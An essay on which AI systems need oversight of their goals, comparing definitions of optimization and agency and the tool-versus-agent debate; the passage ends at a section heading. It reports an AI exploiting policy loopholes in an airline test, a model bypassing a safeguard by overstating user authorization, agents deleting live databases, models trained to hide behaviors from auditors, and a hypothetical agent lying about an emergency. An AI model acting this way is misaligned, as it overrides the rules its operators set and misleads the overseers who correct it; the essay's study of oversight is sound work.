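# Where optimization ends and agency begins: criteria for deciding which AI systems need oversight of their goals

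## Two kinds of program and two kinds of oversight

In artificial intelligence, optimization means finding or bringing about options or states that score high on some measure, called the objective. A programmer may have written the objective down, or an observer may have to infer it. An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of an objective, so the two ideas overlap a good deal. A program that finds the fastest road to the airport and an AI assistant that reads a traveler's email and books the taxi are both optimizing, but people usually think only the assistant has goals that need oversight. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several criteria for telling such systems apart. The choice of criteria matters because finding out what a system is trying to achieve takes far more work than checking its results, and nobody can do that work for every program that optimizes something.

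### A route planner

A map has four junctions, A, B, C and D. The road from A to B takes 4 minutes and the road from B to D takes 5. The road from A to C takes 3 minutes and the road from C to D takes 7. A driver at A wants to reach D as soon as possible.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard method for this problem in 1956. The program keeps the best known time for every junction and always continues from the unvisited junction with the lowest time. Starting at A, it records 3 minutes for C and 4 for B. C is nearer, so the program continues from there and records 3 + 7 = 10 minutes for D. Next it continues from B and replaces the time for D with 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. It then returns the route through B. The method compares whole routes because a route with a shorter first road can take longer overall.

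A person can inspect the program's objective, options and output. The objective is total driving time, written in the program as a sum of minutes. The options are the two routes on the map, and the output is a pair of roads whose times anyone can add up. If roadworks lengthen the road from B to D to 7 minutes, the totals become 11 and 10, and the program returns the route through C as soon as someone corrects the map. When a route turns out badly, the fault lies in the map, the code or the choice of measure (perhaps the driver also wanted to avoid tolls). Real road networks have tens of millions of junctions, so nobody can read through all the options, but the objective is still a single line and an independent program can check any route.

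Programs like this are solvers. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, contrasts solvers with learners: a solver computes the answer from a description of the problem, without any training, while a learner derives its rule from data or experience. Here "solver" means, slightly more narrowly, a program that searches a defined set of options for one that scores best on a written objective. Some solvers, called planners, work out sequences of actions, and Geffner describes them as solvers for models of "goal-directed behavior". So a program can be described in terms of goals even when its goal is a line in an input file, and that description alone can't settle whether its goals need oversight.

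### A language-model travel agent

Now suppose the traveler asks an AI assistant to get them to the airport by six. The assistant has access to their email, a payment card and several booking sites. Products roughly like this exist. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

Such a system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The model alone only produces text, but developers make it into a language-model agent by running it in a loop with tools, so that other software carries out its outputs as actions. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action, and observing the outcome. The travel agent might search the inbox for the flight confirmation, book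 a taxi, see that the driver has cancelled, and start the loop again. This time it could book a train, pay triple for a private car, email a colleague to ask for a lift, or move the traveler's four o'clock meeting. Nobody listed these options in advance, and they would be different on another evening.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that an agent's tools define its action range, the set of things it can do, and that one tool can substitute for another. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a web browser with the user's login, or code run with the right credentials. Removing the Drive tool therefore blocks access to the Drive only if the agent has no browser and cannot run code. A route planner has no such alternatives because it can only return a list of roads.

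The agent's objective is harder to find than its tools because the request contains only part of it. In *Seeking Value*, Mills (2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks for a trip within company policy without specifying whose policy applies or which restrictions govern the booking. A request for a trip "by six" also leaves out the price and what the traveler would be willing to cancel. A solver cannot start until someone supplies the missing values, but a language-model agent can start at once and, unless it stops to ask, fills the gaps with whatever it learned in training.

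Training uses examples to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to a large and varied body of data. Post-training then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward can come from human judgments or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The result is a policy, the rule by which a system turns what it observes into an action. Some policies fit on one line of a manual, but no one writes a language model's policy, which is spread over billions of weights.

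Two recent accounts differ on how far AI agents have goals of their own. The legal article *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists six sources of an agent's goals: the training data, the examples and rewards meant to teach good conduct, the rewards for solving checkable problems, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. It compares training to scolding a puppy for wetting the living-room floor. The owner hopes to teach a general lesson, but the puppy may have learned only about the living room. From this the article concludes that an agent has goals of its own, which no human fully knows or shares. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) is more cautious. It holds that people still set most of the goals of present AI agents from outside, and that the agents are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. Both accounts fit the airport errand,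 but they differ over whether the agent's way of filling the gaps in a request is itself a goal. Identifying six plausible sources does not show that what they produce is stable enough to be called a goal.

### Checking results and checking goals

Oversight of outputs means checking whether particular results are correct, safe and lawful. For the route planner, this means adding up the minutes, and for the travel agent, it means checking that the ticket has the right date and the payment stayed under the limit. Oversight of goals means checking what a system is trying to achieve, including in situations that have not yet come up. Suppose the travel agent has got its user to the airport on time on a hundred ordinary afternoons, and then a strike takes every taxi off the road. It might tell the user that they will miss the flight, or it might falsely claim a medical emergency to a car service.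 The hundred correct bookings are poor evidence of which it will do, because a system that would never lie and one that would lie under pressure could both have made them.

A test at a simulated airline desk shows how the two kinds of check can give different results. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a customer service worker under a policy that forbade changes to basic economy bookings. The model looked for ways around the rule, though no one had instructed it to. In some cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this did not count as a "modification". In others it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed changes, and then changed the flight. Anthropic thought empathy seemed to drive this behavior, because the model had written "This is heartbreaking" about a customer with a death in the family.

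A clerk who checked each step against the text of the policy would have approved them all. Under the test's grading, the correct response was a plain refusal, so the model lost marks. Anthropic inferred the motive from the model's written reasoning, which may not be the real cause, but the pattern persisted through several versions of the model during development, so it was more than a chance output. Whatever tendency training had left, the behavior was easy to correct once the testers knew what to write. When they added that the policy was meant to block every path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

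Finding such tendencies takes the most work. Overseeing a solver is mostly a matter of reading its objective, which stays the same for every map the program receives. A language model has no line of code that specifies its goals, so an investigator has to probe it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 models. Each had been given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model at length and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best of the added tools, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the figure to 58%. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But ten guesses is generous, and real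 auditors do not start out knowing that there is something to find.

The volume of material adds to the work of oversight. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the real internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. No staff could read that many, so Claude reviewed them, and it found nothing else as severe. The search established only what had happened. To learn why the models acted as they did, someone has to work through the individual cases. *How to Count AIs* adds that in everyday use, if people have to watch every decision an agent makes, the cost of watching can cancel out the value of having the agent.

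A criterion for which systems need oversight of their goals can be too broad. If it covers every program that optimizes, developers of route planners must pay for investigations that reveal only what they could learn by reading the code, and the few people able to investigate have less time for the systems that need it. Broad rules also block harmless uses. *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026) reports that United Airlines has restricted AI agents from booking its flights because it sees security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. The airline may be right about the risks, but restricting agents as a class blocks careful booking assistants along with careless ones.

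Oversight that covers too few systems does a different kind of harm. Stein cites commercial agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and notes that they could do this because they had tools for irreversible actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its newer Mythos 5 model still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions". Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less likely to ignore explicit constraints, but Anthropic found rare cases in which it bypassed a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A user who checks only whether the task was done would miss this. Bengio and colleagues call the same two-sided risk in AI policy as a whole the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected from serious harms.

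### Five test cases and four questions

The route planner and the travel agent differ so much that separating them is a weak test of a criterion. Three more systems fill in the range. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. A chess engine searches through possible moves for the one likely to lead to the best position, using a scoring rule that a programmer wrote or that the engine learned by playing against itself. A driverless car takes a destination from its passenger and decides how to steer and brake, often too fast for anyone to approve each decision.

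Existing definitions of an agent do not settle which of these five cases need oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". This is a reasonable description, but it is circular as a test of which systems need oversight, because a closely supervised travel agent would fall outside the definition simply because it is supervised. Chai and Railton avoid drawing a single line. They place systems along seven dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy, and grant even a robot vacuum cleaner a low degree of agency. A company deciding whether to pay for an investigation still needs a cut-off. A contributor to the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*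 called the matter "kind of an open research question".

Laws draw boundaries of their own, some of them by asking whether a system makes inferences, and writers dispute whether a system that only recommends can be left out. Most of the proposals come down to four questions about a system:

1. How goal-directed is its behavior? In other words, how much of what it does can an observer explain by supposing that it pursues some objective?
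2. Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? If the taxi button suddenly ordered a pizza, would the system change what it presses?
3. Did someone write its objective down, or did the system acquire it in training?
4. How open-ended is its choice of actions, on a scale from a fixed list to anything a person at a computer could do?

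## Definitions of optimization tested on simple examples

All four questions assume that an observer can tell when something is optimizing, but researchers disagree about that. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, says that there is no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they "know it when they see it". Several informal definitions exist, and simple examples are enough to show what each one gets wrong.

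### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to score optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List every possible outcome from best to worst, count those at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the total. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimization power, in bits:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

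Suppose a map has 1,024 routes to the airport. A planner that finds the best one scores 10 bits, because only 1 route in 1,024 is that good and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The second-best route would score 9 bits, and the 512th would score 1. The four-junction map in the previous section had only two routes, so finding the better one scores just 1 bit.

Counting routes this way treats them all as equally likely. When they aren't, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the share with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the system had not acted. If half the drivers would have taken the best route anyway, the planner's 10 bits fall to 1. Yudkowsky likewise meant the score to measure how much the result would surprise someone who believed that nothing was optimizing. Alex Altair's *Draft* (2023), an unfinished introduction to the subject, gives the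 example of space probes that land all over a foggy planet and then roll toward each other, which is surprising until someone learns that the planet has craters. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose the baseline.

Whatever the baseline, the score does not measure danger. A chess engine that finds the best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits, and if it does so for 40 moves, each scored separately, it totals 200 bits. The travel agent's choice between telling the truth and claiming a false emergency during the taxi strike scores at most one bit if the two are equally likely, but only the lie could harm someone.

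The score is also a flawed measure of ability. If a programmer adds 1,024 pointless detours to the map, the planner returns the same route but scores 11 bits instead of 10. It gets the same score whether the best route saves an hour or a second. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by scoring outcomes by how far they exceed the worst one, but then anyone can push the score toward zero by adding an imaginary catastrophe to the list. A commenter on that post pointed out that pressing a button that brings about the best possible world takes the same effort as pressing one that delivers a taco, yet the scores are very different.

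Someone also has to rank the outcomes. Whatever string of heads and tails thirty coin flips produce, an observer could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that supposing a goal has to improve predictions. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts the flips just as well as "it wants to land heads", and is simpler.

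### Systems that return to a target

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimization that covers the path as well as the result. An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, is a part of the world that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. The target set corresponds to an attractor in dynamical systems theory.

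Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess, calculates the slope there, takes a step downhill, and repeats. With a start at 1 and steps of 0.05 times the slope, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and on toward 1.414. If someone changes the guess in the computer's memory to 2 halfway through, the next step brings it back to 1.2, and it then climbs toward 1.414 as before. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. The basin of attraction around 1.414 is limited, however, since a start at −1 leads to −1.414.

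The definition fits a wide range of things:

- A team of builders with a blueprint is an optimizing system when taken together with its materials. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back up.
- A tree keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch, and may sprout again from the stump.
- A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot that wants the ball at the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.
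- Billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

Flint compares such systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how cleanly an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. This separation is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory will make it move the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different spot.

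The route planner is a harder case because the program alone corrects some disturbances but not others. On the four-junction map, the program had recorded 10 minutes for D after continuing from C. If someone then overwrites the 10 with 20, the program recovers, because its next step finds the 9-minute route through B and keeps the lower number. If someone overwrites the 10 with 5, the program never recovers, because it replaces a time only with a lower one. The false 5 stays, and the driver gets the slower route through C. The program stops once it has returned its list of roads, so moving the car to another street doesn't change the list.

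The planner, driver and car together do much better. When the driver misses a turn, the phone computes a route from the new position and the driver follows it, so the car reaches the airport from almost anywhere in town. This larger system clearly fits Flint's definition, but an overseer would still want to know which part to examine. Flint thinks this question may have no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Dovetail is more hopeful and holds that an observer can sometimes trace the optimization to one region of a system. Removing parts is a rough way to try this. A driver who reads road signs will still arrive without the planner, though perhaps later, but the car won't move without the driver. In a driverless car, the same test points to the software, because it does the steering. Flint notes that such a car could cope with being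 moved to another street but not with damage to its memory.

### A solver with no path, and a ball with no goal

An early objection to Flint's definition was that optimization need not be a process that unfolds over time. For example, a program can minimize (x² − 2)² by using algebra to find that the slope, 4x(x² − 2), is zero at 0, √2 and −√2. It then compares the function's values at those points and returns √2. This finds a minimum of an explicit objective, which is what most people mean by optimization, but the program never has a guess that moves toward a target.

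Flint replied that many direct methods contain a hidden step-by-step method. Computing √2, for instance, usually takes repeated improvement. But Flint conceded that in a truly direct calculation, such as solving a set of linear equations by elimination, an error introduced halfway through spreads instead of shrinking. Flint preferred to keep the definition despite this departure from ordinary usage, because error correction seemed central to AI and agency. Another commenter tried to include the algebraic solver by treating the computer's memory as the system, since the memory could start with any contents and always end with the right answer. That reading would also make every program that reliably prints something an optimizer.

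The concession limits the definition's usefulness for oversight. Two planners might return identical routes, one by gradual improvement and the other by direct calculation, and only the first would count as an optimizing system. That difference would not help a company decide which planner needed watching.

Flint's definition also includes the ball in the valley, a problem philosophers faced long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts how earlier writers identified two signs of a goal, persistence (the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance) and plasticity (the ability to reach the goal from different starting points). A homing torpedo has both. It can start from the south or the west of its target, and if a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back once they have gone. A ball in a bowl also has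 both, though few people would say that it has a goal. Critics called this fault "overbreadth".

One response is to add a condition. The philosopher Ernest Nagel required internal parts that respond to one another, as the torpedo's sensors and rudder do. This excludes the ball but not a thermostat connected to a heater. Francis Heylighen, as discussed in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), counts only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing flow of energy. The paper objects that this excludes Lenia, a simulated world whose moving patterns meet many of the classic criteria but which has no variable for energy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires an agent to adjust its behavior in light of what has not happened yet, as well as recover from disturbances. A simple thermostat fails that test because it turns on the heating only once the room is cold.

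Dovetail instead accepts that a ball rolling downhill is an optimizer, though a dull one. On this view, agents are a special class of optimizing systems that are "trying" to bring about a change. That seems reasonable, but the difficulty is then to define "trying". Observers also have some freedom in how they describe a system, and can make its basin of attraction look as large as they like by adding irrelevant variables that always fall to zero. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on a reference point that the observer chose.

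### Selection and control

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two activities. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, distinguished them in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Selection means evaluating many options and keeping one. A typical search algorithm constructs a candidate, scores it, and tries again, and only the final choice matters. Control means steering along a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has one flight, receives partial feedback from its sensors, and cannot undo the effect of a turn on later turns.

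Mistakes have worse consequences for a controller than for a selection process. A planner can consider a route that ends in a lake and discard it, but a car that tries the route ends up in the lake. Success is also harder to measure for a controller. A selection process usually has explicit options and an explicit objective, so an observer can compare its choice with a random one, as Yudkowsky's formula requires. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to imagine what else might have happened and may also have to guess the objective.

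This distinction separates the five test cases fairly well. The route planner is a selector, and the thermostat is a controller that does no search. Demski puts the chess engine in both groups, because it considers many moves before making one and every move it makes counts in the game. A driverless car is also a controller, and its software may compare several possible paths before each movement. The travel agent is a selector while it compares fares, but it acts as a controller when it pays for one, since the money is spent and the seat may not be refundable.

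Putting search inside a controller is the best way people know to build a powerful one, but the search relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. A route planner with last year's map may pick the best route on that map and still send its driver into roadworks. The planner's selection can be checked against the map alone, but checking its control requires following the car.

Demski mainly criticized a narrower definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. That definition includes the chess engine and excludes the thermostat. It also excludes plants, which Demski regards as very complicated thermostats, and perhaps guided missiles, which may track a target using formulas instead of search. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before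 they begin to search. A controller without search could still forcefully pursue the wrong thing, although Demski would not expect it to do so through carefully planned deception.

Demski never found a clean boundary between selection and control. One attempt defined selectors as getting perfect feedback on their options, but many search algorithms work with noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. A better attempt was that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample, because the organisms it selects among all really live and die. Demski came to suspect that "selection" and "control" might describe ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system, and admitted to being "somewhat confused" about the whole issue. The rough distinction may still be enough for deciding what to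 oversee, because a person can reject a bad selection before it takes effect, whereas a controller's mistake is already an action.

### The bottle cap

Definitions that look only at effects can also count a passive object as an optimizer, as Daniel Filan argued in 2018 with an example from Demski. Under one such definition, a system optimizes something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A cap on a bottle of water easily meets this definition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap doesn't evaluate or respond to anything. A person who wanted the water to stay in the bottle designed a rigid object of the right shape, and any optimization happened during or before the cap's manufacture.

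Yudkowsky's measure can avoid counting the bottle cap as an optimizer, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" predicts everything the cap does more simply than any goal would. Filan therefore offered a second, more complicated example, the human liver. A person whose liver stopped working would earn very little, so judged by its effects, the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. But the liver breaks down waste products and makes proteins, which helps its owner earn money without being directed at that goal.

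Flint's definition handles the bottle cap better because it rules the cap out as an optimizer. The target, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the set of starting points from which the system reaches it, and a drop that lands outside does not return. But the definition also seems to rule out systems that only preserve what is already there. One commenter imagined a highly capable AI devoted to keeping a chess set in its current position, but indifferent to the pieces once someone had moved them. This AI would be far more worrying than the cap despite having the same formal structure.

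Another commenter on Filan's example proposed a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which would behave exactly like a normal cap until somebody tried to take it off. Similarly, a spending limit on a traveler's payment card keeps the cost of a trip down, and so might an agent that searches for cheap fares, but the limit cannot look for a way around an obstacle. Either could produce a month of low bills, so good results alone do not make something an optimizer, let alone an agent.

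Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system. Ideally, someone could then inspect a program and decide whether it optimizes before running it, which matters if running it is dangerous. In a later review of the example, Filan knew of no definition that had achieved this, and *Defining optimization* still lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases.

### Six properties of a goal-directed system

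In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, also looked inside the system, but used several criteria instead of a single test. He distinguished the goals that designers select a system to achieve from the goals the system itself has. For example, an insect can serve its colony without understanding it, and a program can play a game superbly without representing what winning is. Ngo argued that goal-directedness in the second sense depends on six properties, all of which come in degrees.

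| Property | What it means | In a basic route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world | Absent |
| Planning | It considers many possible sequences of behavior, including long ones | Present, but only for sequences of roads |
| Consequentialism | It chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | Limited to predicted driving time |
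| Scale | Its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future | Absent beyond the trip |
| Coherence | It is unified behind the plan it judges best | Present in a trivial way |
| Flexibility | It changes its plans as circumstances change | Absent until the map or starting point changes |

The planner most clearly lacks self-awareness and scale. It can cause a traffic jam by sending a thousand drivers down the same side street, but it has no representation of itself as the cause. It may plan a trip across a continent, but the only effect of the trip it accounts for is travel time. Flexibility depends on the product, since a satellite navigator with live traffic reports reroutes by itself. Ngo grants such a navigator limited consequentialism for that reason, and perhaps slight traces of the other properties.

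The travel agent more plausibly has most of the six properties. It can plan across bookings, emails and calendars, and consider how a colleague will respond to a message it sends. Its coherence is more doubtful, because an agent that fills the gaps in a request differently from one evening to the next may not have a consistent goal. The list does not weight the properties or set a threshold, so two people could agree on how a system rates on each property and still disagree about whether to investigate it.

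Ngo did not think that a system with all six properties would necessarily be dangerous. A highly goal-directed AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain power over them. An overseer who found all six would still have to identify the system's goal.

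## Whether a system that only recommends needs oversight of its goals

Under one simple rule, a program that displays a plan and leaves the acting to people is a tool, so people need to check only its advice. The rule is appealing because nobody has to identify the goal of a system that cannot act on one. It exempts the route planner, which returns a list of roads, and covers the travel agent, which pays for the taxi. But it also exempts a travel assistant that only lists tickets, and any future planner whose advice people follow without understanding it.

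### Google Maps as the model

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this rule in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Singularity Institute was a charity that wanted to give a future superintelligent agent safe goals. Karnofsky thought it had neglected the easier option of building something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

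Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and the other options that scored well, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can always choose the summary if they can separate the calculation from the step after it, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software allowed this separation. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top answers with their scores instead of speaking one.

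On this account, a tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because neither of its instructions is to change anything in the world. Karnofsky also answered the objection that a planner may need to collect more data, which is itself an action, by saying that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend ways to get more. A second objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to use a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security that stopped them.

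The argument needs the user to see the options, to be able to judge them, and to make the decision.

### A ten-step route and a thousand-step plan

A driving route with ten steps meets these conditions fairly well. The phone shows two or three alternatives, though the program has discarded many more. The driver can look for tolls and unfamiliar roads, add up the minutes if something seems odd, and take a different road at any junction. A bad route usually adds a few minutes to the trip.

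Suppose a company asks a program how to double its sales in five years and gets a plan with a thousand steps. If each step had only two versions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible plans, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, so the managers see almost none of the options. At a minute a step, they can read the plan in about 17 hours, but they still won't know how the steps combine. A loan at step 40 and a supplier contract at step 700 may each be sensible and together leave the company unable to pay its staff, and the plan contains 499,500 pairs of steps to check. Reviewers can also miss flaws in single steps. If ten steps have a serious flaw and a reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each one, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

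Yudkowsky made a similar objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), using examples of short advice whose reasoning people could not follow. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more powerful planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but biologists could not work out for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, users would ask for plans they could understand. The program would then have to choose its explanations by their effect on users' beliefs, and Yudkowsky thought this would bring the danger back.

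In one commenter's example, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide. The prediction was accurate, and it met the patient's request because it led to the end of the disease at no cost.

But a recommendation that people can't understand calls for testing where that is possible. A laboratory, for example, can make the protein and test it. Many scientists now use programs that predict how proteins fold, and the fact that nobody can follow the calculations is no reason to suspect the programs of pursuing goals. The case for examining a system's goals is stronger when the advice was selected for its effect on the reader, as in the example of the patient, or when the advice can't be tested, as with the five-year plan that the company can try only once.

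Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that a planner's objective explains its advice. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scored every possible action, but practical planners skip most of them. Some fast route-finding methods guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best. With a factor of 1.2 and a best route of 50 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 60 minutes, depending on the details of the search. The extra ten minutes hardly matter to a driver. But in business planning, nobody knows what the best plan would be, so many plans could pass as good ones, and someone who read the objective would still know little about which one the managers would get.

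### Whether people keep deciding

Karnofsky expected people to keep making the decisions because most software already left decisions to them. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for human input, as when a computer moves data around in memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. Programs request input when a person's advice is worth the delay.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, used this to argue that agents will displace tools. If a person's review takes up half the time of each stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. In general, if people account for a share *s* of the time, no improvement to the software can speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*s*. As programs get faster, the person's part comes to take up most of the remaining time.

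People can also become the main source of error. In "advanced chess", where a player teams up with a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among moves the program suggested, and this still won games. Gwern writes that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing team's program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

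Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. A short proof shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out the harm an agent may do while learning this. An AI travel agent with a payment card may do better on average than a system that only lists tickets, and still lose a customer's money while it learns.

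The route planner can cause harm although it only recommends. Gwern mentions drivers who follow GPS directions without the skill to check them, and cities where navigation apps have allegedly made traffic worse. Traffic can get worse even when every recommendation is correct. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 25 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 50 cars. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 25 + 10 = 35 minutes. Then a short side street opens that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The planner sends everyone that way, the narrow roads slow to 20 minutes each, and the trip now takes 40. Nobody can do better by switching alone, because a narrow road plus a wide one would take 45. This effect is called Braess's paradox. Nobody has to investigate hidden goals to find the harm,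 because the planner's objective is each driver's own travel time. The city can ask the company to change that objective.

YouTube's recommendation system is a more troublesome example. Gwern notes that it moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning. The reward depends on what viewers do after they see the recommendations. Karnofsky's conditions hold at every click, since the viewer sees several options, can judge a video by watching some of it, and decides what to click. Yet training favors recommendations that lead viewers to do what is rewarded. The argument that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone depends on the assumption that nobody has optimized the display for its effect on the user.

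### Bounded services

In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed limiting an AI system's task instead of forbidding it to act. Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with broad aims. Each service would do a bounded job with a set amount of time and resources, deliver the result and stop. The company with the five-year plan could use one service to forecast sales, another to draft contracts and a third, from a different developer, to look for flaws in the drafts. A service may act on the world, as a delivery robot does, but none of them has to plan five years ahead.

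Drexler did not claim that this would make agents harmless or prevent people from building them. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who can build a safe general agent could probably build an unsafe one by the same methods, whether or not its parts were tools. Combining services also makes oversight harder. If someone connects the forecasting, drafting and reviewing services in a loop and gives the loop the goal of doubling sales, an inspector who examines each service will find three narrow jobs, so the bounds have to apply to the combination as well.

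### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has proposed removing the goals themselves. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the system's action range.
- Goal-directedness is the system's tendency to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. This is narrower than the usual sense, in which an observer only needs to find the goal useful for explaining behavior.
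- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

The paper argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control in the ways its authors fear. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralyzed, may be highly intelligent but can do very little. The proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only kind of output would be the probability that a statement is true in a given context. A company's managers could ask how likely a contract was to lose money, and it would answer with a number and an explanation.

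The case for removing goals starts from how easily a goal can be reversed. A chess program selects moves to win, but a programmer could make it select moves to lose by changing one sign. Facts about chess do not determine which goal the program should have, so the goal is an arbitrary choice. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice so that it can pursue it.

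Probabilities are different because the evidence and starting assumptions determine the right answer. Suppose a program predicts whether a bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, and the bridge has been jammed on half of all days. Standard training scores the program by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and its best answer is 50%. If the developer gives jammed days twice the weight in the score, the best answer rises to 67%. The extra 17 points reflect the developer's preference rather than evidence about the bridge. The 2025 paper classes a predictor trained in the standard way as having no goal, and one trained with the doubled weight as having a preference.

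Scientist AI's design follows from this argument. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Each question goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions. Each question is also meant to have only one correct probability, leaving the system nothing to choose.

### Objections to removing the goals

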